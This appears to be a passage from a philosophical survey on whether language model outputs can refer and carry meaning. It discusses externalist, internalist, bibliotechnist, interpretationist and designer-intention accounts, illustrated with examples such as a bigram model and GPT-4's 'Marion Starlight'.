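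Putnam also considered speakers who know nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech," she says something false, so her word "beech" must already stand for beeches. It does so partly because of how people have used the word in the past and partly because she defers to those who know about trees.

### From Luke's message to a model's output

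Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against a version of the argument from form, according to which a model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings as input.

Their reply starts with Luke, who has only one belief about Peano apart from trivialities, such as that people call him "Peano". That belief is false of Peano and true of Gödel, and Luke couldn't tell the two apart. Yet his message says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke wouldn't even need a belief about what Peano's contemporaries called him. Both men might have gone by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and acquired their present names later, and Luke's "Peano" would still refer to Peano. So the word refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, not because of what Luke knows about him.

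Suppose a model learns from the same article that Luke read. Its input includes the same name with the same history. The model may have no access to that history, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks it leads back to the discoverer of incompleteness. If the chain from Peano to Luke also extends to the model, the model's word refers to Peano too.

Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge how much their argument depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. They think that systems such as ChatGPT look more like Luke than like the ants, because they use language in fairly ordinary ways, but they treat this only as initial evidence of membership. They also claim only that the model's word might refer to Peano, not that the model itself does. They do seem to have refuted the inference that a model's words can't refer because it has only ever seen text.

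A critic might still require a speaker to draw some of the usual inferences from a word, for instance from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That wouldn't exclude models, because they learn connections between words even though they are said to lack connections between words and the world.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the story of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with anyone is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well, and one day he sends the Peano sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that he has referred to Peano. The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks a life confined to text rules out reference. But Izzy also sends "Get me out of here!", and readers will naturally assume that he means it. A sceptic who thinks models lack intentions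 as well as contact with the world can accept everything they say about him.

### Borrowing a name

Kripke thought that a chain of use preserves a name's reference only if each person who picks up the name intends to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. In his example, someone hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for her pet aardvark. Her use of the name is causally linked to the emperor, but she is talking about the aardvark because she doesn't intend to keep the earlier reference.

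Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this condition. They point out that a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so Luke's ignorance of Peano doesn't show that he needs no intention. If Kripke is right, the externalist argument still depends on whether a model can have even the minimal intention to use words as other people do.

But the aardvark example supports only part of Kripke's condition. It shows that a new intention can break a chain, not that the chain breaks whenever nobody intends to preserve it. A weaker rule, that a name keeps its reference unless its user gives it a new one, would handle the case equally well. A model that outputs the Peano sentence hasn't renamed anything, so under the weaker rule its "Peano" still refers to Peano. But a parrot taught to squawk the sentence would also pass this test, because it got the name from someone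 who was talking about Peano and hasn't renamed anything. A defender of the weaker rule must either accept that the squawk is about Peano or say what the parrot lacks and the model has.

Philosophers disagree about whether models join the chain of communication. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, defends a Kripkean account on which a model's names and kind terms inherit their reference from the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but allows that the outputs can be true or false for another reason. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, calls the Kripkean strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an approach based on Austin's work. Koch has since defended the causal account against Green.

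### One name, many bearers

Intending to preserve a name's reference isn't always enough either. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo presumably meant to use the name as his informants did, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island it refers to today. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it. Most of what people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island. Much of this information can be false, because the name's reference depends on where the information came from.

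Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this idea to machines. They assume Kripke was broadly right but think philosophers have built too many assumptions about human beings into the details. Evans's proposal suits their purpose because it makes reference depend on where information originated, not on what anyone intended. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of passages that mention Peano, and most of their content goes back, through textbooks and biographies, to the man's life and work. On Evans's proposal, the model's "Peano" refers to him, even if some of the passages confuse him with Gödel.

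The proposal may work better for the model than for Luke, who has only one piece of information to go with the name. If the article's writer took a fact about Gödel and attached the wrong name to it, Gödel is the source of that information, and Luke's message might turn out to be true. One could avoid this by considering everything Luke's community associates with "Peano", not just what Luke does. But then it matters again whether a speaker belongs to the community, and Mandelkern and Linzen couldn't settle that for models.

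Shared names cause more trouble, as with the bank customer called Muhammad. If we count all the information in the training text associated with his name, the dominant source may well be the Prophet, or perhaps the boxer, but certainly not the customer. The proposal is plausible only if we count just the information the model is using on this occasion, most of which comes from the customer's own records. A model's context-dependent vectors could keep the various Muhammads apart, somewhat as separate files would.

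Something must still determine which file is in use. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes a related complaint about externalism in general. A historical chain may connect a word to its referent, but it doesn't explain how a model selects, in a given context, among the many things associated with the word, such as Paris in France and Paris in Texas. For human speakers, Evans appealed to an intention to take part in one naming practice and not another.

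When a model produces an ambiguous word, the surrounding text has to settle what it means. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They suggest looking at the neighbouring sentences, or checking whether the model also gave a higher probability to the names of other birds. A sceptic will object that these are ways of finding out which meaning a word has, so they presuppose that it has one. The objection has some force for an isolated sentence. It has much less when the prompt contains a customer's bank records and a question about him, because it is hard to see what else could be needed to make the answer about him.

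### Water but not oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history can't ground its reference even for human speakers. He starts from a theory of explanation on which every why-question involves a contrast. If someone asks why John developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, when José and Maryan didn't, a good answer is that John had untreated syphilis and they didn't. The answer is good because it cites a difference between John and the others, even though only one untreated case in ten leads to paresis.

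History passes this test in Putnam's example. "Water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to XYZ because H<sub>2</sub>O played a part in the history of the word and XYZ didn't. But that history can't explain why "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to oxygen. Whenever people have used the word in the presence of H<sub>2</sub>O, they have also used it in the presence of oxygen, so both have the same place in its history.

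Ostertag tries several repairs. One is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only around pure samples of H<sub>2</sub>O and never around pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for glasses of ordinary drinking water. Another repair restricts the deference to chemists' scientific exchanges, but this leaves unexplained how a speaker could defer to only those exchanges without having any relevant beliefs. Even in the laboratory, chemists use the word differently for different purposes. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept water with any normal mix of isotopes, while one who is measuring the effect of isotopes won't.

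Mandelkern and Linzen have a partial answer, because they appeal to the history of *referential* use behind a model's inputs, not to causal contact alone. People have used "water" to refer to H<sub>2</sub>O but not to refer to oxygen. This appeal would be circular in a theory of how words first come to refer, but it isn't circular in an account of borrowing, since a model doesn't have to start the practice. If earlier speakers somehow settled that "water" stands for the liquid and not for one of the elements in it, later users can inherit the result.

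Ostertag's contrastive argument is therefore a stronger objection to the view that history fully explains reference than to the claim that models inherit references from people. His other objection, that borrowers need the intention Kripke describes, applies directly to models. He accepts that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either is true.

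### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism itself. As internalists, they locate meaning in speakers' minds and think of words as instructions to the brain's systems for thought and planning. They hold that people understand each other because their individual languages overlap, not because everyone shares a language whose words are linked to objects.

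Critics complain that externalists generalise from a narrow class of words. The histories of "Peano" and "water" begin with something a person could have pointed to, unlike those of "democracy" and "love". Words such as "here" and "us" are even harder for externalists to explain, because their reference depends on the speaker's situation, and it isn't clear where a language model is or which group it belongs to.

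This complaint extends to the Peano sentence, because nobody could have pointed to arithmetic or to incompleteness and given it a name. But Putnam's point about elms may still help. Luke can use "incomplete" in its technical sense because logicians defined it and he defers to them, so a history of use can pass on a definition as well as a link to an object. It can't settle what "here" refers to, because that changes from one use to the next.

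Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection, which they take from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, is that people, not words, refer to things. They argue that the ants' trail and Luke's text give a reader the same kind of data, and that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects an intention behind the text. That can't be the whole difference, because Luke would still have said something false about Peano if his friend had dismissed the message as a fault in the phone. Baggio and Murphy could appeal instead to Luke's intention, which they also think is necessary, but then they need a reply to the cases in which a speaker's words don't mean what the speaker intends.

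They also imagine a model that became as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia, but learned only from ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They think its outputs would obviously have no philosophical significance. An externalist can agree and treat the example as evidence for her own view, because the two models perform equally well by stipulation and differ in that only one learned from words people had used to talk about things.

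Baggio and Murphy want to keep judging outputs true or false. They fear that if "Peano taught in Bologna" were false only because users choose to interpret it in a certain way, there would be nothing to judge except competing interpretations. They therefore propose that a model's text can be *about* electrons, or about Peano, although neither the model nor its words refer to anything. The text has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. This concedes a great deal, because a sentence that is about Peano and represents him as having done something he didn't do seems to have all it needs to be false.

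### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić avoid the question of whether chatbots have the right intentions by arguing that people's words don't depend on such intentions either. They base their case on psychological models of speech, in which a speaker starts with a concept she wants to put into words. The concept activates an entry in her mental dictionary, and the activation spreads to related entries, so that "dog" also activates "cat", "bark" and "bone". The most active entry is selected, and later stages turn it into sounds. Sometimes a neighbouring entry is selected by mistake, and the speaker says "tennis bat" when she wanted "tennis racket".

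Stone and Stojnić conclude that the entry a speaker's mind selected determines which word she has produced, whether or not she intended it. Two speakers have used the same word if their entries go back, through chains of speakers, to the same coining. "Racket" in the sense of noise goes back to a Middle English imitation of the sound, while the word for the sports equipment came through French from Arabic. The aardvark's name is likewise a new word spelled like the emperor's. That is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both of them. If this is right, Kripke didn't need an intention to explain the aardvark case.

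They argue that once a speaker has produced a word, it has its ordinary meaning whatever she had in mind. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, the cat family, might slip and say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." What she said is false, not meaningless, even though she didn't intend to use the word "rats" at all. She would lose the point in a trivia contest even if everyone realised it was a slip.

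One account fits both the trivia contestant's slip and the case of Sita, who called a cricket bat a bat and meant the animal. Sita's mind selected the entry for the animal, the contestant's mind selected the entry for rats, and each of them said what the selected word means. The cases seem to conflict because what Sita had in mind apparently determined what she said, whereas what the contestant had in mind made no difference.

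This supports Stone and Stojnić, but it also raises a problem for them. They describe linguistic meaning as something an audience can recover even when the speaker meant something else, and Sita's audience couldn't recover it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye face a harder problem, because if literal meaning requires a suitable intention behind each word, "rats" had no meaning when the contestant said it. They could reply that a general intention to speak English is enough, and she did have that. The slip doesn't show that words could keep their meaning without that general intention.

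Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's context-dependent vectors serve as its dictionary entries, and that the model acquires them from words with the right history. This would explain how a chatbot differs from the parrot, which only reproduces a sound. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess.

Their evidence that models select words in this sense is weaker than they suggest. The studies they cite mainly examined BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, and looked at how it processes words already in its input. A chatbot that produces "racket" first gives a token a high score. It computes a vector for that occurrence of the word only afterwards, when it reads its output back in. The studies leave open whether the state that produced the score was already specific to one sense. It probably was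 if the preceding text is about tennis, because the same state must also fit whatever comes next.

### Pronouns and the rules of discourse

A sentence with "she" or "him" needs more than dictionary meanings to express a proposition. Stone and Stojnić hold that rules of the language also determine whom a pronoun refers to. These rules rank the people mentioned so far in a conversation by prominence, and "she" refers to the highest-ranked female.

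What a pronoun refers to depends largely on how the clauses are related. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz acted because of what Phil did, "him" is Phil. If the speaker is comparing two things that happened to Stanley, "him" is Stanley, because in a comparison the pronoun refers to whoever was in the same grammatical position in the previous clause.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a rule can settle what a pronoun refers to, overriding both common sense and the speaker's intention. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find this sentence defective. They hear the speaker as having used "her" for Reagan by mistake. If they were just working out what the speaker probably had in mind, they could easily take "her" to mean Thatcher, whom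 Bush might well worship. According to Stone and Stojnić, that reading remains unavailable even when the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, unless she stresses "her".

The example is good evidence that there are such rules, at least for readers who share the judgment, but something in the speaker is still needed. The rules assign Phil or Stanley to "him" only once it is settled whether the sentence gives a consequence or a comparison. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two sentence structures with the same words, so something must determine which one a speaker has produced. For a person, it could be whatever process selected the structure. A chatbot would need an internal state that distinguishes the two, and evidence about the senses of single words doesn't show that it has one. The Peano sentence avoids this difficulty because it contains no pronouns.

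### What complaints about chatbots presuppose

Stone and Stojnić also argue from the way people criticise and praise chatbots. Complaints about flattery, like Guinzburg's complaint about fabrication, presuppose that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful. To accuse a chatbot of flattering its users by agreeing with them, one must know what its sentences mean and compare that with what the users believe. Developers who try to make models honest also assume that outputs can be true or false, and so do people who praise a chatbot's answers. The journalist Ezra Klein reported that GPT-5 had found almost a dozen camps for his children on two awkward dates, "all of them real", and he enrolled them in one.

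The sceptic redescribes all this as talk about how readers take the text, or as talk within a pretence. Stone and Stojnić object that this reasoning could make all meaning, including the meaning of what people say, a matter of what readers think. That objection goes too far against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who can reply that people have the necessary intentions and chatbots don't. But the objection is fair when someone makes a slip, because the speaker then lacks the specific intention too.

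The practice of criticism shows what critics assume, and they could all be mistaken. Klein's success is harder to explain away, because he found actual camps using the names in the output. A sceptic can reply that the system drew on text in which people had used those names for those camps, but externalists appeal to this same history. The two sides can agree on the history and still disagree about whether it is enough for literal meaning.

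Stone and Stojnić imagine Guinzburg's conversation coming from a hidden team of human writers, or from a simple program that stitched together and paraphrased passages people had written. She would have had the same complaints, and they think a theory of meaning should treat the cases alike. But this argument alone would also apply to marks that ants had traced in the sand by coincidence. A reader who didn't know their origin would have made the same complaints, yet Stone and Stojnić agree that marks made by accident aren't words. The program differs from the ants, again, in the history of its words.

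### Linguistic content without mental content

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's sentences could be meaningful even if its internal states weren't about anything. Theories of what makes a mental state about something often require the state to have a function involving the world, such as helping a frog catch flies. Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a model such a function, since a model could learn to predict an invented language equally well if none of its words stood for anything. He considers later training on human ratings too marginal to provide one. That is less convincing now that developers also train models extensively on whether their programs run and their answers are correct. But his main claim doesn't depend on it, because he thinks different conditions determine whether the use of a sentence is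 meaningful.

He borrows the philosopher Emma Borg's distinction between establishing a convention and following one. People may have needed intentions to establish a convention, but those who use it later don't necessarily need the same intentions. Language differs from thought because a speaker can rely on a system that other people have already made meaningful.

One way to develop this is through the distinction Evans drew in his later work between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal directly with the person named and can add information about him. Consumers store some of that information and depend on producers, but when they use the name they refer to the person as fully as producers do. Peano died in 1932, so practically everyone alive is a consumer of his name, including Luke's logic teacher. Grindrod suggests that models are consumers too. They can answer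 questions about the people and places they name and rephrase the answers, and even GPT-2 did fairly well at sorting names into people, places and organisations without special training for the task.

Evans still required speakers to show that they intend to join a particular practice, mainly because different bearers can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the later conversation might settle which bearer is meant. He admits that words such as "that" remain difficult, because many theories that don't appeal to intentions explain such words by gestures, tone of voice or what the participants can see.

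Ruth Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker. On her account, people keep using a word or a grammatical form because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. They keep using declarative sentences because these often give hearers true beliefs. Declarative sentences do this by corresponding to states of affairs in a regular way, which gives them truth conditions. A particular sentence inherits its function from earlier sentences of its kind, and keeps that function even when it fails to perform it. So the Peano sentence could be false because of the function sentences of its kind have had, whatever was happening in the system that produced it.

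The one condition is that the function must help explain why the words were produced again. It doesn't help explain the ants' trail, which is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks it does help explain a model's outputs, because training makes a model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word. He thinks this is not true of a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before, because its analysis of past use is too shallow to capture why people chose their words.

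That line is hard to defend. Stone and Stojnić count even the stitching program's output as meaningful because its passages came from people. A bigram model's statistics come from people too. If a bigram model built from logic textbooks happened to output "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", each word would be there because logicians had often written it after the previous word. Grindrod needs to explain why this dependence on the textbooks is not enough to make the output meaningful, when a deeper dependence would be.

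## The case that content is borrowed from human writers and designers

A logic textbook's sentences about Gödel are meaningful because a person wrote them, even though the press that printed them has no beliefs about him. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a language model's sentences could be meaningful for the same reason. They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's description of models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, into a view they call bibliotechnism. Bibliotechnists hold that models only transmit what people have already put into words, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If they are right, any meaning in a model's outputs must come from people.

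Lederman and Mahowald say that an occurrence of a word has basic meaning if an agent (something with beliefs, desires and intentions) produced it directly. All other meaningful occurrences have derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", that occurrence of the name has basic meaning. In a printed copy of the biography, the name still refers to the poet, but its meaning is derivative because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so if a page blows into a broken photocopier that makes copies by accident, the name on those copies still refers to Shakespeare.

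The externalist arguments mostly concerned single words. They may explain why "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, but the words in a sentence also have to combine into a claim. Models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, and copying alone can't explain how those sentences get their meaning.

### A false sentence from two true ones

Lederman and Mahowald approach new sentences through the n-gram model, a much simpler kind of program. It samples each word from the words that followed the previous *n* − 1 words in the training text. If *n* is 1,000, there is nearly always only one continuation, so the model copies its training text as a photocopier would.

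Smaller values of *n* give new sentences. Suppose the training text consists of just two sentences, both true:

- Peano proved that curves can fill squares.
- Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

A bigram model, with *n* = 2, looks at only one previous word. The probability that word *w* comes after word *v* is

*P*(*w* | *v*) = (number of times *v* *w* occurs) / (number of times *v* occurs)

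The model starts with "Peano" or "Gödel", each with probability ½, and "proved that" always follows. The next word is "curves" or "arithmetic", each with probability ½ because each follows "that" once in the training text. The remaining words are certain. The model therefore outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. It outputs "Gödel proved that curves can fill squares" with the same probability, so half its sentences are false even though it was trained only on true ones.

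| Previous words the model uses | Probability of the Peano sentence |
|---|---|
| None (*n* = 1) | About 1 in 1.2 million for any six words |
| One (*n* = 2) | 1 in 4 |
| Two (*n* = 3) | 1 in 4 |
| Three (*n* = 4) | 0 |

At *n* = 4, the model can no longer produce the sentence, because only "curves" follows "Peano proved that" in the training text and the model can only copy. At *n* = 1, the model ignores context and draws words at random. Lederman and Mahowald treat each draw as copying one word from the text, so the words keep their meanings and "Peano" would still refer to Peano. But they judge that a sentence produced this way means nothing as a whole. The words have lost the "glue" that joined them, and their order is a fluke, as if the wind had blown sand into the shape of a sentence.

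If the bigram model's sentence has any content, the model can't have borrowed the claim from a human writer. One person wrote about Peano, another wrote about incompleteness, and neither connected the two. The model can have borrowed only their words and perhaps a way of putting words together. This weakens the comparison to libraries, which transmit information that someone already had. Derivative meaning might explain how a new false sentence gets its truth conditions, but a claim that nobody had made before isn't transmitted knowledge.

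### What holds a new sentence together

To explain the glue, Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that finds the names in a sentence and replaces each with a name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564". They think this sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has considered it before. The name and the rest of the sentence have different histories, but their combination isn't accidental, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of its input.

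Lederman and Mahowald call this causal sensitivity to a feature of the input. As a rough test, they suggest asking whether the outputs would reliably have the feature if the data had it, and reliably lack it if the data didn't. They prefer intelligibility to grammar as the feature to test for in general, because a string can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English.

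Modern language models seem to pass this test. Nearly all their outputs are intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Intelligibility doesn't require truth, so a model that invents facts can still pass. It also doesn't matter that a model operates internally only on numbers. A photocopier responds only to patterns of ink, yet it reliably turns pages of words into more pages of words. This is a fair reply to the objection that tokenisation breaks text into meaningless pieces, because the test is whether the whole process preserves the right features.

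The bigram model is harder to classify. Lederman and Mahowald discuss one that outputs "Shakespeare wrote plays". "Plays" depends on "Shakespeare" only through "wrote", and they think this connection is too weak, so the sentence probably isn't meaningful as a whole. In an earlier draft, they call this much more of a borderline case than the random words. On their view, the bigram model's Peano sentence probably has no truth value. But if the name-swapping program received the sentence about Gödel and drew "Peano", it would output the same string, with words from the same two sources, and this time the string would be false.

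With only two training sentences, the bigram model does well on the rough test, because all four of its possible outputs are intelligible. If we add a third sentence, "The theorem that Gödel proved is famous", the model can also output "Peano proved that Gödel proved is famous", which is nonsense. The model is now less reliable, but it can still produce the Peano sentence from the first two training sentences by the same steps. It would be strange if adding a sentence about a famous theorem made the Peano sentence meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that they offer the test as neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity. But then we have to judge which connections are strong enough, and Grindrod faced the same difficulty with bigram models. This matters less for a current model, in which every word can depend directly on all the words before it.

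### Photocopies of *Silent Spring*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, means what it does because Carson had communicative intentions when she wrote the original and the copier didn't significantly alter her text. By contrast, a photograph of the ants' trail has no more meaning than the trail, because there was no meaning to preserve. And someone who copies Carson's book by hand and makes terrible mistakes may not preserve her meaning.

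They then present a dilemma about what it takes for a string to be "intelligible". In one sense, a string is intelligible if a reader can interpret it by the conventions of some language. Such interpretations are easy to find, since there are endless possible languages, and they give a model's outputs only ersatz meaning, the kind readers supply by pretending. In the other sense, the reader's interpretation has to match the producer's. Then nobody can understand a model's outputs, because a model without communicative intentions has no interpretation to match.

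The first half of the dilemma doesn't quite fit the account it is meant to refute. Lederman and Mahowald say explicitly that marks made by the wind can be intelligible without meaning anything, so they don't hold that being interpretable makes a string meaningful. Their account depends on a model's outputs being intelligible *because* its training text was, a connection the wind's marks lack. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have this connection either. They argue that a model responds only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, and they support this by imagining a community whose language has English grammar but quite different meanings. Even if they are right, a photocopier also responds only to something that accompanies meaning, namely ink, and its copies still have meaning.

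The second half requires too much of producers. A reader understands the photocopied book by matching Carson's interpretation, and the copier doesn't need one of its own. But the comparison with photocopies does break down when a model produces a new sentence. Nobody meant that sentence as a whole, so there is no original meaning for the process to preserve.

The sentence may still have a meaning. Suppose a scanner compresses documents by reusing similar-looking digits, and it prints "17 square metres" on a copy of a floor plan where the architect wrote "14". Nobody meant 17, but the architect would complain that the copy gives the wrong area, and a buyer who relied on it would be mistaken about the size of the room. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the "17" is false only within the reader's pretence, but that seems strained for one digit on a page where they accept that everything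 else is literally meaningful. If the altered figure is literally false, a mechanical process can produce a false statement that nobody intended, provided that enough of the surrounding text comes from people. The example doesn't settle the case of language models, which alter far more than one digit, but it does show that text can have a meaning without preserving the original one.

Bibliotechnists might instead say that model outputs have only what Grice called natural meaning, as smoke means fire. Lederman and Mahowald doubt this would work, since it isn't clear what the outputs would be signs of. Another problem is that natural meaning can't be false, because smoke doesn't mean fire if there is no fire. If the Peano sentence had only natural meaning, it could mislead people, but it couldn't be a false statement about Peano.

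### Who was Marion Starlight?

Some words in a model's output have no human originals. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and then give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century and published a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy. Starlight was later involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which oversaw the Reign of Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, the backlash that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text used the name for him, GPT-4 can't have borrowed that reference from the text. They didn't check the training text, but they stipulated that GPT-4 would succeed at the task only if the text contained no such use.

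Lederman and Mahowald proposed a second task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes it using the names. The things named wouldn't have existed before the model drew them. They expected models to manage this, citing research in which models drew pictures with code and manipulated the pictures' parts, but they didn't report testing it. Their argument concerns what would follow if a model succeeded, so GPT-4's actual ability matters little to it.

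The Starlight text is weaker evidence of reference to Robespierre than it first seems. Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with him. The earlier draft by Lederman and Mahowald quotes more of the answer, in which Starlight's pamphlet also defends the rights of the third estate, the commoners. The most famous pamphlet on that subject was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived Robespierre by four decades. GPT-4 never wrote down a choice, so it may have selected Robespierre at the start or assembled a description of a typical revolutionary one plausible phrase at a time. The picture task avoids this problem because anyone can see which part of the picture a description fits.

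If the new names do refer, a bibliotechnist has to find another human source for their reference. One candidate is the people who rated the model's answers during training. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models produce apparently meaningful text without such training, and they conjecture that these models could do the same tasks. Another candidate is the user, who asked for a new name and may intend it to stand for whoever the answer describes. Lederman and Mahowald object that if a random word generator happened to produce the same request, they think "Marion Starlight" in the model's answer would still refer to Robespierre. But on their own account, a randomly generated request means nothing as a whole. Their intuition about how a model's answer to such a request would refer is weak grounds for dismissing what users contribute in ordinary conversations.

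Lederman and Mahowald consider readers the most promising source of meaning for a model's outputs. Cappelen and Dever suggest interpreting outputs in the way that gives the interpreter the most knowledge, which would explain why marks made by the wind mean nothing, since nobody can learn from them. Lederman and Mahowald object by imagining a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain" to English speakers. People could learn about the weather from the frog, but it doesn't seem to be speaking English.

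A bibliotechnist could also deny that the new names refer but hold that the words around them are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response, though it implies that the names only appear to be meaningful.

A less demanding option starts from the words that describe Starlight, which have ordinary histories. A description can fit someone whether a person or a machine produced it, and regardless of any intention behind it. This suits anyone who holds, as Stone and Stojnić do, that the meaning of a speaker's words doesn't depend on her communicative intentions. Even in the Kripkean picture that Koch defends, a description can give a name its first bearer, and other people can then pass the name on. "Marion Starlight" could stand for whoever the surrounding text describes, and a name in the picture task could stand for, say, the square on the left.

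This works well for the square but less well for a historical figure whom the text partly misdescribes. If a speaker has Robespierre in mind and credits him with Sieyès's pamphlet, she is mistaken about Robespierre. But if the name stands for whoever fits everything in the text, one false detail may leave it standing for nobody, and the text can't misdescribe him. If the name instead stands for whoever fits most of the details, Robespierre, Saint-Just and Couthon may fit about equally well. Kripke's account also requires someone to intend to use the description to introduce the name. So descriptions can supply a candidate for what a new name refers to, but it is still unclear what makes them do so when nobody has that intention.

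### From new names to beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald see a simpler explanation in a standard theory, on which people introduce a name by intending to use it for someone. If GPT-4 intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, that theory explains why the name refers to him. But if models have no intentions, we need either a new theory of how names are introduced or a reason to deny that these names refer.

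Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, attributing intentions to a model is a much smaller commitment than it sounds. On this view, which they trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts little, because there is no independent way to tell when the apple wants to. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee predicts that she will buy some, that she won't want more after several cups and that she may want it again tomorrow. Physics could in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

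People can also be wrong about what explains behaviour well. A user might talk to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for an hour and conclude that it has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one can predict ELIZA's behaviour, including its mistakes, better by describing it as a lookup table. They think a modern model is different. If a user tells it that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. One can easily predict most of this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor, whereas predicting it from the model's billions of weights would be hopelessly complicated. Even if the model invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

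Interpretationism therefore gives different accounts of the Peano sentence depending on what else the model does. Suppose a chatbot outputs it once but names Gödel whenever a user asks who proved incompleteness, and otherwise answers like someone who knows that Gödel did. Then the hypothesis that it believes Peano proved incompleteness would be a poor predictor of its other answers. The sentence would be more like a slip of the tongue, which Lederman and Mahowald say we explain by biology rather than by what the speaker believes. If the chatbot kept crediting Peano and also dated Peano's proof to 1931, the belief would explain its answers well. If it contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs at all.

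Interpretationism doesn't require a model to be conscious or especially intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald note that on many views spiders and fish have beliefs and desires too. It also doesn't require an internal state that corresponds to each belief, which makes it much less demanding than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, on which an intention must connect an internal state to behaviour. Many philosophers reject interpretationism for this reason. Two systems could behave alike even if one worked out its answers and the other looked them up in an enormous list, and many people would want to say that only the first had beliefs.

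Lederman and Mahowald claim only that new names should make us somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. We observe that GPT-4 produced the name and the description, but we have to judge whether the name *refers*. Someone who thinks that reference requires intentions, and that models have none, will not judge that it does. The argument has force only for people who are already more confident that the names refer than that models lack intentions.

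An interpretationist doesn't need the judgment, because she can test the attribution's predictions directly. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, it should later answer that Starlight was born in Arras and trained as a lawyer. If it was only assembling a typical revolutionary, repeated runs from the same point in the conversation should give different birthplaces and professions. We can't distinguish these possibilities from one conversation. Consistency over many questions would support the attribution, which is the same kind of evidence as in Lu's case and doesn't depend on whether the name refers.

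### What the designers intended

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025), the philosopher Samuel Wheeler argues that a model's outputs have meaning and truth value because its designers intended it to give true answers to questions, and largely succeeded.

Wheeler's first example is an e-mail account he shares with his son, who is also called Samuel. Their bank sends messages such as "Message for SAMUEL: You've scored the chance to shop for your next car." Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Wheeler explains this by the general intentions of the bank's programmers and staff, and by the customer's intention when he wrote his name on a form. Similarly, his thermostat displays a truth when it shows that the temperature is 70.3 °F. It has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display truths.

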